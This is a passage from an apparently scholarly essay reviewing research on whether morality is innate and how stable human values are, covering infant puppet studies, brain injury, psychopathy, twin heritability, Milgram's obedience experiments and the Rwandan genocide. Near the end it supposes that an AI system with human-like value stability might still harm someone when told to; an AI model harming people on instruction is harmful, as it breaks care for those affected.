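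In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) report that they twice failed to repeat one of the simplest results showing that babies prefer helpers. They also list the earlier evidence, which had looked strong. By Hamlin's count, 179 of 215 babies chose the helper in three scenarios: the hill, a box the main puppet cannot open, and a ball it drops. Babies also seemed to care about more than outcomes. At eight months they preferred a puppet that tried to help and failed to one that tried to hinder and failed. At ten months they preferred the helper only if both puppets knew whether their actions would help.

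### Reaching for the helper

Salvadori and colleagues first tested 24 nine-month-olds with the box, and 15 reached for the puppet that had helped to open it, which could easily happen by chance. They then changed the procedure on Hamlin's advice and had a new team run it on another 24 babies. This time 12 chose the helper, and 17 reached for whichever puppet was on their right.

Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, followed up this last detail by giving each of 20 babies five choices in a row. On the first choice, 65% took the helper, much as in the earlier work. But many of the babies then switched, and nine almost always took the puppet on one side. Experimenters vary the side the helper is on, so a habit of reaching to the right can't by itself make a group of babies appear to prefer helpers. But it adds noise and makes a single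 reach weak evidence of what one baby likes.

Another objection, from Scarf and colleagues, was that babies simply liked the puppet they associated with bouncing, because the climber in the original show bounced when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effects of the bounce and the climber's gaze, and concluded that gaze mattered more. Babies favoured the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which showed them where it was trying to go.

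Her reply left open why other laboratories kept failing to find the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to rule out a mistake in procedure. They used animated films from Hamlin's laboratory, sent her recordings of their pilot sessions, and began the experiment only once she had confirmed that the method was close enough. Sixteen of their 32 babies reached for the helper, compared with 23 out of 32 in Hamlin's laboratory with the same films. An earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, had also found larger effects in the work of Hamlin and her collaborators than elsewhere. Her team may be better at putting babies at ease, or something else about its sessions may push babies towards the helper.

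To settle the question, 37 laboratories on five continents ran one agreed version of the hill experiment, with a plan registered in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, with Hamlin as the last-named author, reports the result. The laboratories tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and could use the data from 567. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, in which the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. If about half of the 567 babies saw the social version, chance could have shifted its result by roughly six percentage points either way. For these films, the result therefore rules out a preference anywhere near the 93% of 2007, and even a much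 weaker one of 60%.

The result's implications for other films and puppets are less clear. Michael Frank, one of the co-authors, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the original finding may have been a false positive, but that the new films may also have been poor at bringing out a real preference, perhaps because they were too fast. Although many babies took part, they all saw the same set of stimuli, and in other large collaborations the procedure has affected results much more than the population has. Frank admits that this second explanation isn't very cheering either, since a group of experts had designed the new version to work. It also makes the preference a weaker foundation for morality. Real helpers differ from one another far more than two sets of puppets do, and a baby whose preference depends on the speed of a cartoon would often miss them. A nativist can answer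 that real people give babies many cues, such as voices and faces, that the cartoons lack.

In *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?*, Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues (2026) retested the box scenario with two new samples of nine-month-olds and ran a meta-analysis of earlier work on it. Their results are listed under *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* in the replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research. According to the entry, 58% of 24 Norwegian babies and 57% of 30 Javanese babies chose the helper. The atlas classes the replication as failed because neither figure differed significantly from chance.

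Calling these studies "failed" is accurate but can mislead when samples are this small. In a group of 24, at least 18 babies must choose the helper for the result to be significant by the usual standard. If 64% of all babies truly preferred helpers, fewer than one such study in five would reach that number. Across the box studies by Salvadori, Nighbor and Rimol, about 71 of 122 babies (58%) picked the helper on their first choice. That isn't significant either, but it's roughly what a weak preference would produce, and well below the 75% that Hamlin and Wynn first reported for the box.

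The 64% figure is the pooled preference for helpful, comforting or fair characters in *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 children up to 32 months old. It includes unpublished studies and counts both reaching and looking as measures of preference. The margin of error was three or four points, and the preference hardly varied with age. But studies with larger samples found smaller effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although the meta-analysis detected no such bias. It also pools studies of fairness and comforting with studies of helping, so it cannot confirm the hill experiment's result in particular. This evidence suggests that many babies probably have a slight preference for characters that treat others well, but nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably in experiments.

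### Looking at the helper

Researchers can also measure how long babies look at something, rather than what they reach for. Looking takes little muscular control, so this works with very young babies, and it gives a continuous measure over half a minute instead of a single reach. It also doesn't require a stranger to hold puppets in front of the baby. However, babies may look longer at something because they like it or because it surprises or puzzles them.

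*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) uses both readings in the same set of experiments. Over a video call, 24 babies at home watched a bear drop its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. When the two rabbits appeared side by side, the babies looked at the helpful one for about ten seconds on average and at the other for six and a half, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. Here the researchers interpreted longer looking as liking.

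In the next experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite. The babies didn't look significantly longer at the last scene, as they might have if it had surprised them. They showed some preference for the rabbit that had been nicer overall, but only in one of three analyses. When the odd action came first, the preference disappeared, and 35 of 69 babies looked longer at the nicer rabbit. This matters because hardly anyone a child meets is helpful every time. If a child can form a view only of people who never vary, he has to learn how to judge nearly everyone he knows. Other researchers have found that even four-year-olds do not reliably tell inconsistent characters from consistently kind or unkind ones.

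Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a preference for consistent helpers when the 37 laboratories did not. The ball scenario may be easier to understand than the hill, and looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. The large study also took place soon after pandemic lockdowns, when babies may have been wary of strangers. The pandemic can't explain the failures of 2015, 2017 and 2020, which all used earlier data. The other two explanations are plausible, but the meta-analysis found little difference between scenarios or between looking and reaching.

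The youngest babies tested so far were about five days old (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*). Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that looped two short films of faceless grey balls. In one pair of films, a ball either approached another ball or backed away from it. In the other pair, a ball tried twice to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it either to the top or to the bottom. Eighteen newborns saw each pair.

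The newborns looked at the approaching ball for 44.5 seconds and at the retreating one for 25.1. They looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering one for 30.1. In both cases, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier film. Other newborns saw control films in which the first ball lay still, so there was nothing to approach or help, and they showed no overall preference. A third experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, repeated the helping and hindering films with 18 more newborns, and 14 again looked longer at the helping film.

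The groups were small, and in the second experiment the babies preferred the helping film only during the first of its two showings. During that showing, the control group looked longer at the film in which the ball was pushed down. The third experiment, the most careful of the three, had no control group because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns, so it doesn't show whether the films' social meaning held the babies' attention.

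If the result is right, though, learning is a very unlikely explanation, because a five-day-old has seen almost nothing. But what it inherits may not be moral. Geraci and colleagues leave open whether newborns respond to goodness or just to one thing matching another. In the helping film, the second ball continues the movement the first was attempting, and in the hindering film, it reverses that movement. A baby who enjoys watching things move in agreement would therefore look longer at helping. The control films don't exclude this, since a ball that lies still isn't attempting any movement for the other to match. Geraci and colleagues also point out that the visual system seems sensitive to whether figures face, chase or help each other, so the preference might need very little thought.

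These experiments don't show anything close to a moral attitude in Prinz's sense, which involves guilt and blame. A baby who reaches for a helpful puppet may simply want a useful friend. The experiments are also weak evidence for a moral grammar, because a show with one helper and one hinderer involves no side effects and no choice between doing harm and allowing it. The studies of failed helpers are better evidence, since they suggest that babies attend to what someone is trying to do, but children need to understand aims for nearly everything they do with other people. The experimenters also didn't follow the babies into adulthood, as they would have to do to show that a core stays intact. The closest evidence Geraci and colleagues mention is work in which babies' concern for others in distress, from three months on, predicted how helpful they were later.

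### What early brain damage takes away

If part of the brain stores inherited moral rules, damage to it might remove the rules but leave other abilities intact. Researchers have paid most attention to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) summarises what happens to adults who injure this region. Their language, memory and general intelligence are typically normal, but they become self-centred and impulsive, make poor decisions, feel less than they used to, and fly into rages when frustrated. Neurologists have called the condition "acquired sociopathy".

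Damage in childhood is much rarer and tends to have worse effects. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured the region in infancy. Both had normal basic mental abilities but had behaved badly for years, and punishment and treatment had done little to change this. Patients injured as adults can usually still explain why it would be wrong to steal, but Anderson's two patients could not reason about moral dilemmas at an adult level and talked mostly about who would get into trouble. They also did badly in a gambling game in which players must learn that some decks of cards pay well at first but lose money in the end.

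In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues directly compared patients with early and late damage. They gave patients short stories in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting another person, and asked whether they would do it. Patients injured in childhood or adolescence accepted these selfish acts more often than healthy people did, while patients injured as adults rejected them about as often as healthy people. The samples were small because such injuries are rare, but the difference matches what Anderson's cases suggested. People seem to need this region to acquire concern for others' interests as a standard of judgment, but much less to keep that standard.

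Boes and colleagues add the case of a boy they call B.W., who had a malformation there from before birth. He grew up in a small American town with caring, educated parents and five siblings, none of whom had behavioural problems. From the age of six he stole, lied and flew into rages. His parents described a "cause and effect problem" in which they would punish him for something and he would do it again the next day. At 11 he set fire to things in his church because he didn't like going. After his father restrained him one evening to protect a sibling, he waited until the next day, then crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. He scored 9 on a parents' questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits, while the three siblings old enough to be rated scored 1 each. His intelligence was average or a little above.

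B.W.'s epilepsy and many medicines complicate his case, as do the abnormal cells surgeons found in his left amygdala, a region important for emotion. But his case still makes it hard to believe that a good home is enough, because his siblings had the same parents and the same lessons, and they learned to behave. If Sterelny is right that children learn morality mainly through the way adults organise their world, this can work only for a child who is equipped to benefit.

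The equipment need not contain any moral rules. B.W. couldn't plan ahead, bear frustration or learn from punishment, and Anderson's patients couldn't learn to avoid a losing pack of cards. These are general failures of emotional learning, in which the outcome of an action doesn't change how someone feels about doing it again. Prinz thinks children become moral through this kind of learning, so he would expect them not to become moral without it. A nativist would expect the same if the innate moral structure works through emotion. The lesions are therefore strong evidence against the view that a clever child could learn morality by reasoning alone, but they don't help us choose between Prinz and Haidt.

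An adult with a new brain injury keeps the judgments she learned but loses much of the feeling and self-control that made her act on them. Even empathy can change in adulthood. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 89 people with various traumatic brain injuries, in which 60.7% reported low emotional empathy, compared with 31% of similar people without injuries. The figure did not depend on how severe the injury was or how well the patients could think. Spouses sometimes say that the person who came home is a stranger. Steady conduct in adults thus depends on emotional machinery that keeps working, as well as on what they learned as children.

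### Knowing the rules without caring

Psychopaths, who lack remorse and concern for others, allow a similar comparison, though they have no obvious brain injury. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked imprisoned psychopaths and other prisoners about moral breaches, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. He used the usual test of whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The psychopaths said that both kinds would still be wrong. Blair had expected them to say that both would be acceptable, and he suspected that they wanted to look reformed. But they mentioned the victim's suffering less often than the other prisoners did when explaining why an act was wrong. He concluded that they lacked an early emotional response to others' distress that children need to develop the distinction between moral and conventional breaches.

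In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a list of acts and told them in advance how many of these most people consider wrong even when no rule forbids them. The prisoners had to pick out those acts, so they could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, although some traits that make up the score, including emotional coldness, were associated with slightly worse answers.

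So psychopaths can often say what is wrong but lack much of the concern that would make it matter to them. Blair's theory needs to be weaker than his original version, because his prisoners seem to have failed the moral and conventional questions partly because of how he asked them. The finding is also awkward for the idea of a moral grammar. If the grammar is intact in psychopaths, it evidently doesn't produce decent behaviour on its own, and something else keeps other people's conduct steady.

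### What twins can and cannot show

Callousness seems to run in families, and twins help to show how far this is due to genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must be genetic. Researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the two correlations:

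h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

Suppose a questionnaire measures how much people mind cheating, and the scores correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Then h² = 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, so genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores. The identical twins' correlation is 0.1 higher than this, so growing up in the same home accounts for another 10%. The remaining 50% comes from experiences the twins didn't share and from measurement error. If parents treat identical twins more alike than they treat fraternal ones, the method will overestimate the genetic share.

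In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues applied this reasoning to teachers' ratings of a large sample of seven-year-old British twins. Genetic differences accounted for most of the difference between very callous, unemotional children and the rest, and the shared home accounted for almost none of it. Antisocial behaviour was also far more heritable in callous children than in children who misbehaved without being callous. This fits the evidence from B.W.'s family. A child can inherit a weak response to other people's distress, and a home that works for his siblings may not make up for it.

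The evidence conflicts on whether moral opinions are heritable. In 2017 Kevin Smith and colleagues tested whether moral foundations theory explains political differences. They reasoned that if conservatives and liberals differ because they have inherited different foundations, people's scores on the foundations should be heritable and fairly constant. They found little evidence of heritability, and the same people's scores changed a good deal from one survey to the next. But in 2023 Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates studied two samples of twins and found substantial heritability for two broad concerns, one with harm and fairness to individuals and the other with loyalty, authority and purity. They also found some further genetic influence on particular foundations.

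Part of the disagreement may come from different statistical methods. Zakharin and Bates estimated the underlying concern that people's answers have in common, rather than analysing raw scores. Careless or ambiguous answers count as variation that twins don't share, so they lower the heritability of a raw score. If half the variation in a questionnaire's scores is such noise, a concern with a true heritability of 0.6 will appear to have one of 0.3. Estimating the underlying concern makes the later result easier to believe, but further removed from the answers people actually give. It doesn't show that Smith and colleagues were wrong about how changeable those answers are.

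Whichever is right, neither result tests whether humans share an innate moral faculty. Heritability measures how much of the variation between people is genetic, so a moral grammar that everyone inherited would have a heritability close to zero, as having thumbs does. High heritability wouldn't be evidence for an innate faculty either. Political attitudes and religious devotion are both partly heritable, but that doesn't imply a gene for any particular denomination. A general temperament can make a moral opinion heritable. For example, someone who is easily disgusted may come to care more about purity. The callous children are more informative, because they suggest what happens when a particular ingredient of morality is weak.

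### What societies agree on

In 2019 Oliver Curry and colleagues looked for morals that people everywhere share. They searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgments they found were almost always favourable. The one clear exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed daring.

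These seven are better candidates for universal values than the rule against harm, which Prinz dismissed as empty, because values like bravery and returning favours are specific enough that the claim that every society holds them could be false. But the researchers did not find all seven in every society's records, and ethnographers may be more likely to record praise for generosity than indifference to it. Societies that agree that certain kinds of behaviour are good can still disagree about what to do when two kinds conflict, as when a man's brother has stolen from the village. Empiricists can also explain the agreement as they explain other universals, by what a society has to teach to last.

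Societies agree much less about how to judge someone who did wrong by accident. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues told people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, stories about theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. The person in the story acted deliberately in some versions and accidentally in others. Intent made some difference in every society, but how much varied greatly. People in Los Angeles judged accidents much less harshly than deliberate wrongs, while people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged the two almost alike. Judgments also depended on the kind of wrong, and people tended to judge poisoning the water harshly even when it was an accident.

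This variation is a problem for moral grammarians, who give intentions a central place. A principle that matters enormously in one place and hardly at all in another does little to explain why people's judgments are robust. That remains a problem even if, as a defender could say, everyone inherits Mikhail's way of analysing actions and culture determines how much weight intentions carry. If babies already distinguish failed helpers from failed hinderers, as the baby experiments suggest, they can read intentions long before their culture teaches them how far intentions excuse harm. The ability to read intentions therefore looks inherited, or at least very early, while the moral rule about using it looks learned.

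### Which theories the evidence favours

The evidence best fits the modest theories, which hold that people inherit traits that shape how they learn morality. Humans seem to be born with an interest in how others treat one another and, unless something goes wrong, to develop the capacity to feel for people and to attach feelings to actions. Carruthers describes roughly this, and Prinz would accept most of it. Sripada and Stich's specialized mechanism for learning norms remains possible, but the brain injuries and twin studies can be explained without anything so specific. Haidt's "first draft" of morality fits the evidence reasonably well if it consists of emotions that make some lessons easier to learn, but less well if it means five or six separate moral modules.

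The moral grammar theory fits this evidence least well. The experiments with babies can be explained without it, psychopaths can make much the same moral judgments as other people without behaving any better, and a supposedly basic principle about intentions varies widely between societies. The strictest form of empiricism also fails, because B.W. had good teachers and could not learn from them.

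So the second premise of the argument about AI is partly true. Inherited structure helps explain why most children, raised in very different homes, come to care about other people. It doesn't yet explain why adults keep the particular values they learned. Evidence from patients injured as adults suggests that moral judgments, at least, can survive damage to a system that children need to acquire them.

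## How stable are human values?

Moral judgments can survive a brain injury in adulthood, but most people's values face more ordinary tests, such as getting older, living through a war, taking orders from a bad boss or moving abroad. Some kinds of stability are common in humans and others are rare, so whether human values are robust depends on which kind is meant.

### Over the years

Most long-term research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divides values into ten kinds. Benevolence, for example, is care for the people close to you, and universalism is care for everyone and for nature. Others include power, achievement, security, tradition, conformity and self-direction. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbours, such as conformity and security, usually lead to the same choice, while opposites, such as conformity and self-direction, lead to different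 ones. For example, an employee whose manager asks for something objectionable can't both obey and follow their own judgment.

In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks everybody should have equal opportunities, and rate how much that person is like them. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. The scores therefore measure how much a respondent cares about each value compared with the others, and would not reveal a decline in how much they care about all of them.

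When a group's values change, its members can keep the same rank order even as their mean level rises or falls. Suppose three sisters rate the importance of power at 2, 3 and 4, and ten years later at 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between their old and new scores is a perfect 1, because the sisters are in the same order with the same gaps between them, yet all three now care more about power. Correlations are the usual evidence that values are stable, but they could stay just as high if a whole population became crueller.

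For *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 811 pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries at the beginning and end of a school year. Pupils who cared about a value more than other pupils did at the beginning mostly still did at the end, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.68 for the ten values. But on average, pupils came to care slightly more about power and achievement, and slightly less about benevolence and universalism. The researchers also followed two groups of new students at the University of Kent and a group of Australian adults. In all four groups, when a value became more important to someone, the values next to it on Schwartz's circle tended to become more important too, and those opposite it less important.

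Studies of adults over longer periods mostly find moderate to high correlations. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average correlation rose from 0.69 over the first interval to 0.77 over the second, so their values seem to have been becoming more stable. Even so, on average they came to value achievement less, and benevolence and universalism, taken together, more. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and described their priorities as highly stable. The main exception was that women's security, tradition and conformity values became less stable after age 50.

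The longest of these studies, a Dutch one, used seven surveys of 1,599 people over twelve years and found an average correlation of only 0.44 (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*). *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, which reports a nine-year study of Americans who were about 45 at the start, gives much lower figures.

| Study | People | Interval | Correlation |
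|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 secondary-school pupils | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 119 and 129 university students | 3 months and 1 year | 0.48 to 0.76 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people in their twenties | 4 years, twice | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 (average) |
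| *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* | middle-aged adults | 9 years | 0.13 to 0.23 |

These figures understate how stable values are, because questionnaires are noisy. In the Dutch study, the average correlation between surveys only one year apart was 0.53. Few people's values can have changed that much in a year, so most of the shortfall from 1 probably comes from people answering the same question differently on different days. If values did not change during that year, dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 removes the noise and gives about 0.83. This correction is rough, but it suggests that most of the Dutch adults kept roughly the same position relative to one another. Noise may also explain some of the low figures in the midlife study, which measured each value with a single question.

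Young people's values change most. Over the twelve years, the average correlation was 0.34 for the youngest Dutch generation and 0.47 for the baby boomers. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in two long-running German studies that people's values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

Major life events may matter more than age. Among the Australians, those who had experienced more upheavals, such as a bereavement, changed their values somewhat more (a correlation of 0.25), while older people changed slightly less (−0.15). The upheavals did little to predict which values would change or in which direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest, for instance, that after a shock one person may turn to religion while another gives it up. In the midlife study, however, life events were unrelated to changes in values. The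 Australian sample was small, so the link between events and value change is uncertain.

### After a disturbance

A changed answer in a survey could mean that someone has changed her mind for good, or that she was in an odd mood. Two surveys can't tell these apart, but three can. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same question again and again. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the last one:

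yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here yₜ is the answer in survey t, and vₜ is whatever has influenced the person since the previous survey. Because the next answer starts from this one, the influence lasts. In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed personal baseline, U:

yₜ = U + vₜ

Suppose a man is asked how strongly he agrees that a working mother can be as close to her children as any other mother. On a five-point scale he answers 4, and two years later he answers 2. If he has updated his view, the best forecast of his third answer is 2. If he has a settled disposition, any influence affects only one answer and then disappears. Both answers are then equally good evidence of his baseline, so the best forecast is their average, 3.

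Kiley and Vaisey combine the two forecasts in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The number φ is the weight on the more recent answer. It equals 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition, and moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant. With α = 0, β = 1 and φ = 0.6, the forecast for the man would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, which is much closer to the average of his two answers (3) than to his latest answer (2).

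They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using groups who answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. For 75 questions they found no evidence of lasting change. The other 108 showed some, but usually not much, and most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. People's views on race, gender and civil liberties had mostly settled by the time they were old enough to take part.

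One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched between yes and no from the first survey to the second. If all of them had settled dispositions, either of their first two answers was equally likely to be the odd one out, so about half (129) should have repeated their second answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

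That count is probably too low, because the 129 include some people who changed for good. If L people changed for good and half of the remaining switchers repeated their second answer by chance, then L + (257 − L)/2 = 147, so L = 37. This is still only 1.6% of the sample, so lasting change was rare over those four years even after the correction.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They treated each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every group for only three questions, all about habits or possessions: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars.

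A settled disposition need not be a firm conviction, because someone who answers almost at random also shows no lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found that answers about racial stereotypes were nearly that unpredictable, whereas people reported their views on abortion consistently and seldom changed them for good. The model's φ would also miss an event that moved everyone's answers by the same amount, because the constant α would absorb the shift.

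Four years is also a short time. If 1% of people changed their minds permanently in every two-year period, nearly a fifth would have done so after forty years. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six much longer-running studies and found that people do change lastingly, but only a little compared with how much they differ from one another. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and similarly found that change within a person was common but generally small. They argue that the two sides should have been asking how much people change rather than whether they do.

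Values can also return to normal after a public shock. Bardi and colleagues describe research by Markku Verkasalo and others, who found that security became more important to people after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later fell back to its earlier level. The researchers surveyed different people each time, so they could not track individuals, but the pattern is what we would expect if people had settled dispositions.

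### Under pressure

People can keep a value for decades and still fail to act on it when someone tells them not to. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he said was an experiment on memory. Each man had to give another man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly insistent prompts. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

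Many of them sweated, trembled or stammered as they did so. Men who had stopped caring about hurting a stranger would have had no reason to be so upset. Their judgment and feelings seem to have stayed much the same even as they acted against them.

Small changes to the situation greatly changed how many people obeyed. When two other apparent participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 men went to the end. In 2014 Nick Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants had given the maximum shock. The famous 65% is therefore the result of one version, not a general rate of human obedience.

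Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in a 2009 study. To spare participants distress, he stopped at 150 volts, when the man receiving the shocks first demands to be let out. In Milgram's version, 79% of those who passed this point went on to 450 volts, the maximum. In Burger's basic condition, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. The difference was small enough to be chance. Nobody knows how many of Burger's participants would have reached the end, and he had also turned away volunteers who seemed likely to find the experiment too stressful.

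Burger's sessions raised doubts about whether obedience is the right word. The last of the four prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is the most like a direct order, and none of his participants continued after hearing it. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants carried on because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work, and stopped once he resorted to direct orders. If so, the men were putting one value, being useful to science, ahead of another. That would make them less blindly obedient, but their concern for the victim would be no more robust, since a stranger in a laboratory coat could so easily get them to put something else first.

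When Milgram later asked his participants whether they had believed the shocks were real, 56% said they had fully believed it. In 2019 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed his records and found that those who believed it were more likely to disobey. A man who thinks the shocks are fake doesn't go against his values by giving them, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people harm others. But men who had gone to 450 volts also had a good reason to say afterwards that they had thought the shocks were fake.

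In real atrocities, there is no such doubt about what participants believed. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people, or roughly 14 to 17% of adult Hutu men, took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. He counted anyone who joined an attack on civilians to kill or seriously injure them. Earlier guesses had ranged from tens of thousands to millions.

This means that about one in six or seven Hutu men attacked civilians within a few months, when in an ordinary year almost none of them would have. More than four in five did not take part, though some of them may never have faced pressure to do so. Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and many described pressure from other Hutus and fear of the war more than any old hatred of Tutsis. Convicts have an interest in blaming circumstances, but lifelong murderous values couldn't easily explain why so many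 men had lived peacefully beside their victims until that spring. A moral prohibition that seems absolute in peacetime can fail in a large minority of people once their leaders and neighbours turn against it.

### Across generations and borders

Whole societies can also reverse a moral judgment without violence. The British Social Attitudes survey has asked people about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex since 1983, when 17% called them "not wrong at all". The figure fell to 11% in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, and rose to 67% by 2022. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40% of American adults in 1972 supported a law against interracial marriage, and that thirty years later the view had become so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

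A society can change like this even if nobody changes their mind, because the old die and the young replace them. Kiley and Vaisey think this is how most cultural change happens, and they suggest it explains much of the growing support for legal marijuana. Gay rights are an exception. Answers to all six of their questions on the subject showed lasting change within individuals, probably because politicians and the press gave the issue so much attention. So adults can revise even a moral judgment when enough people around them are doing the same.

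Such changes can also reverse. The polling company Gallup found that 71% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2022, but only 64% did a year later. A long upward trend is therefore not evidence that people have reached a judgment they will keep.

Migration changes the society around a person much faster than generational change does. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent living in Russia, who moved to Finland. After the move, they valued universalism and security more than before, and power and achievement less. Two years after the move, part of this change had reversed. Migration seems to have disturbed their values without replacing them, much as the September 11 attacks disturbed people's concern with security.

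Adults who choose to move to the country of their ancestors are an easy test of stability, because they may already share some of its values and they grew up somewhere else. Carruthers' account would predict larger changes in people who moved as small children.

### Do the concerns last while their application changes?

These findings can be reconciled if people keep their abstract concerns but change their minds about what those concerns require. A woman who has always cared about fairness might decide at fifty that fairness includes letting gay couples marry. She would then vote differently, though her score for universalism would hardly change. This explanation fits both the Dutch study, in which adults' broad priorities kept much of their order over twelve years, and the speed with which opinion on gay rights changed in Britain and the United States.

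But abstract concerns may last partly because they are vague. People who disagree about nearly every law can all say that they care about fairness, and they can keep saying it after changing their minds about a law. Averaging can also make values look more stable than they are. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, describes a survey of 80,814 people in which Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues split Schwartz's values into narrower ones. Older people cared more than younger ones about being attuned to others' needs, but less about helping them. Both belong to benevolence, so the differences partly cancelled out in the broader score. The survey didn't follow the same people as they aged, so it can't show that anyone changed, but it does show how an average can stay steady while its parts shift in opposite directions.

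Specific opinions can also be stable. Most Americans settle their views on abortion by age 18 and then keep them, even though abortion is as concrete a question as gay marriage. Growing acceptance of same-sex relations may come from extending an old concern with fairness to new people, but it could equally come from a weakening concern with purity or tradition, in which case an abstract value has changed too. To find out, researchers would have to track the same people's abstract values and specific judgments through a period of rapid change and see which changed first.

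Adults who give a broad priority more weight than most people do therefore tend to keep doing so, and to return to it after a disturbance. But under pressure many will act against a value they still hold, and over generations a society can come to approve of what it once condemned. So human values are robust mainly in adults whose surroundings stay much the same. An AI system with values as stable as a person's might keep them for years and still harm someone when told to, so that stability gives little reason to expect it to be safe.

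## What keeps human values steady?

Any explanation of why human values are steady also has to account for the times when they fail. Someone who credits inherited drives, for instance, has to explain why those drives didn't stop so many of Milgram's volunteers from following orders to give a stranger what appeared to be painful electric shocks.

### Learning and steering

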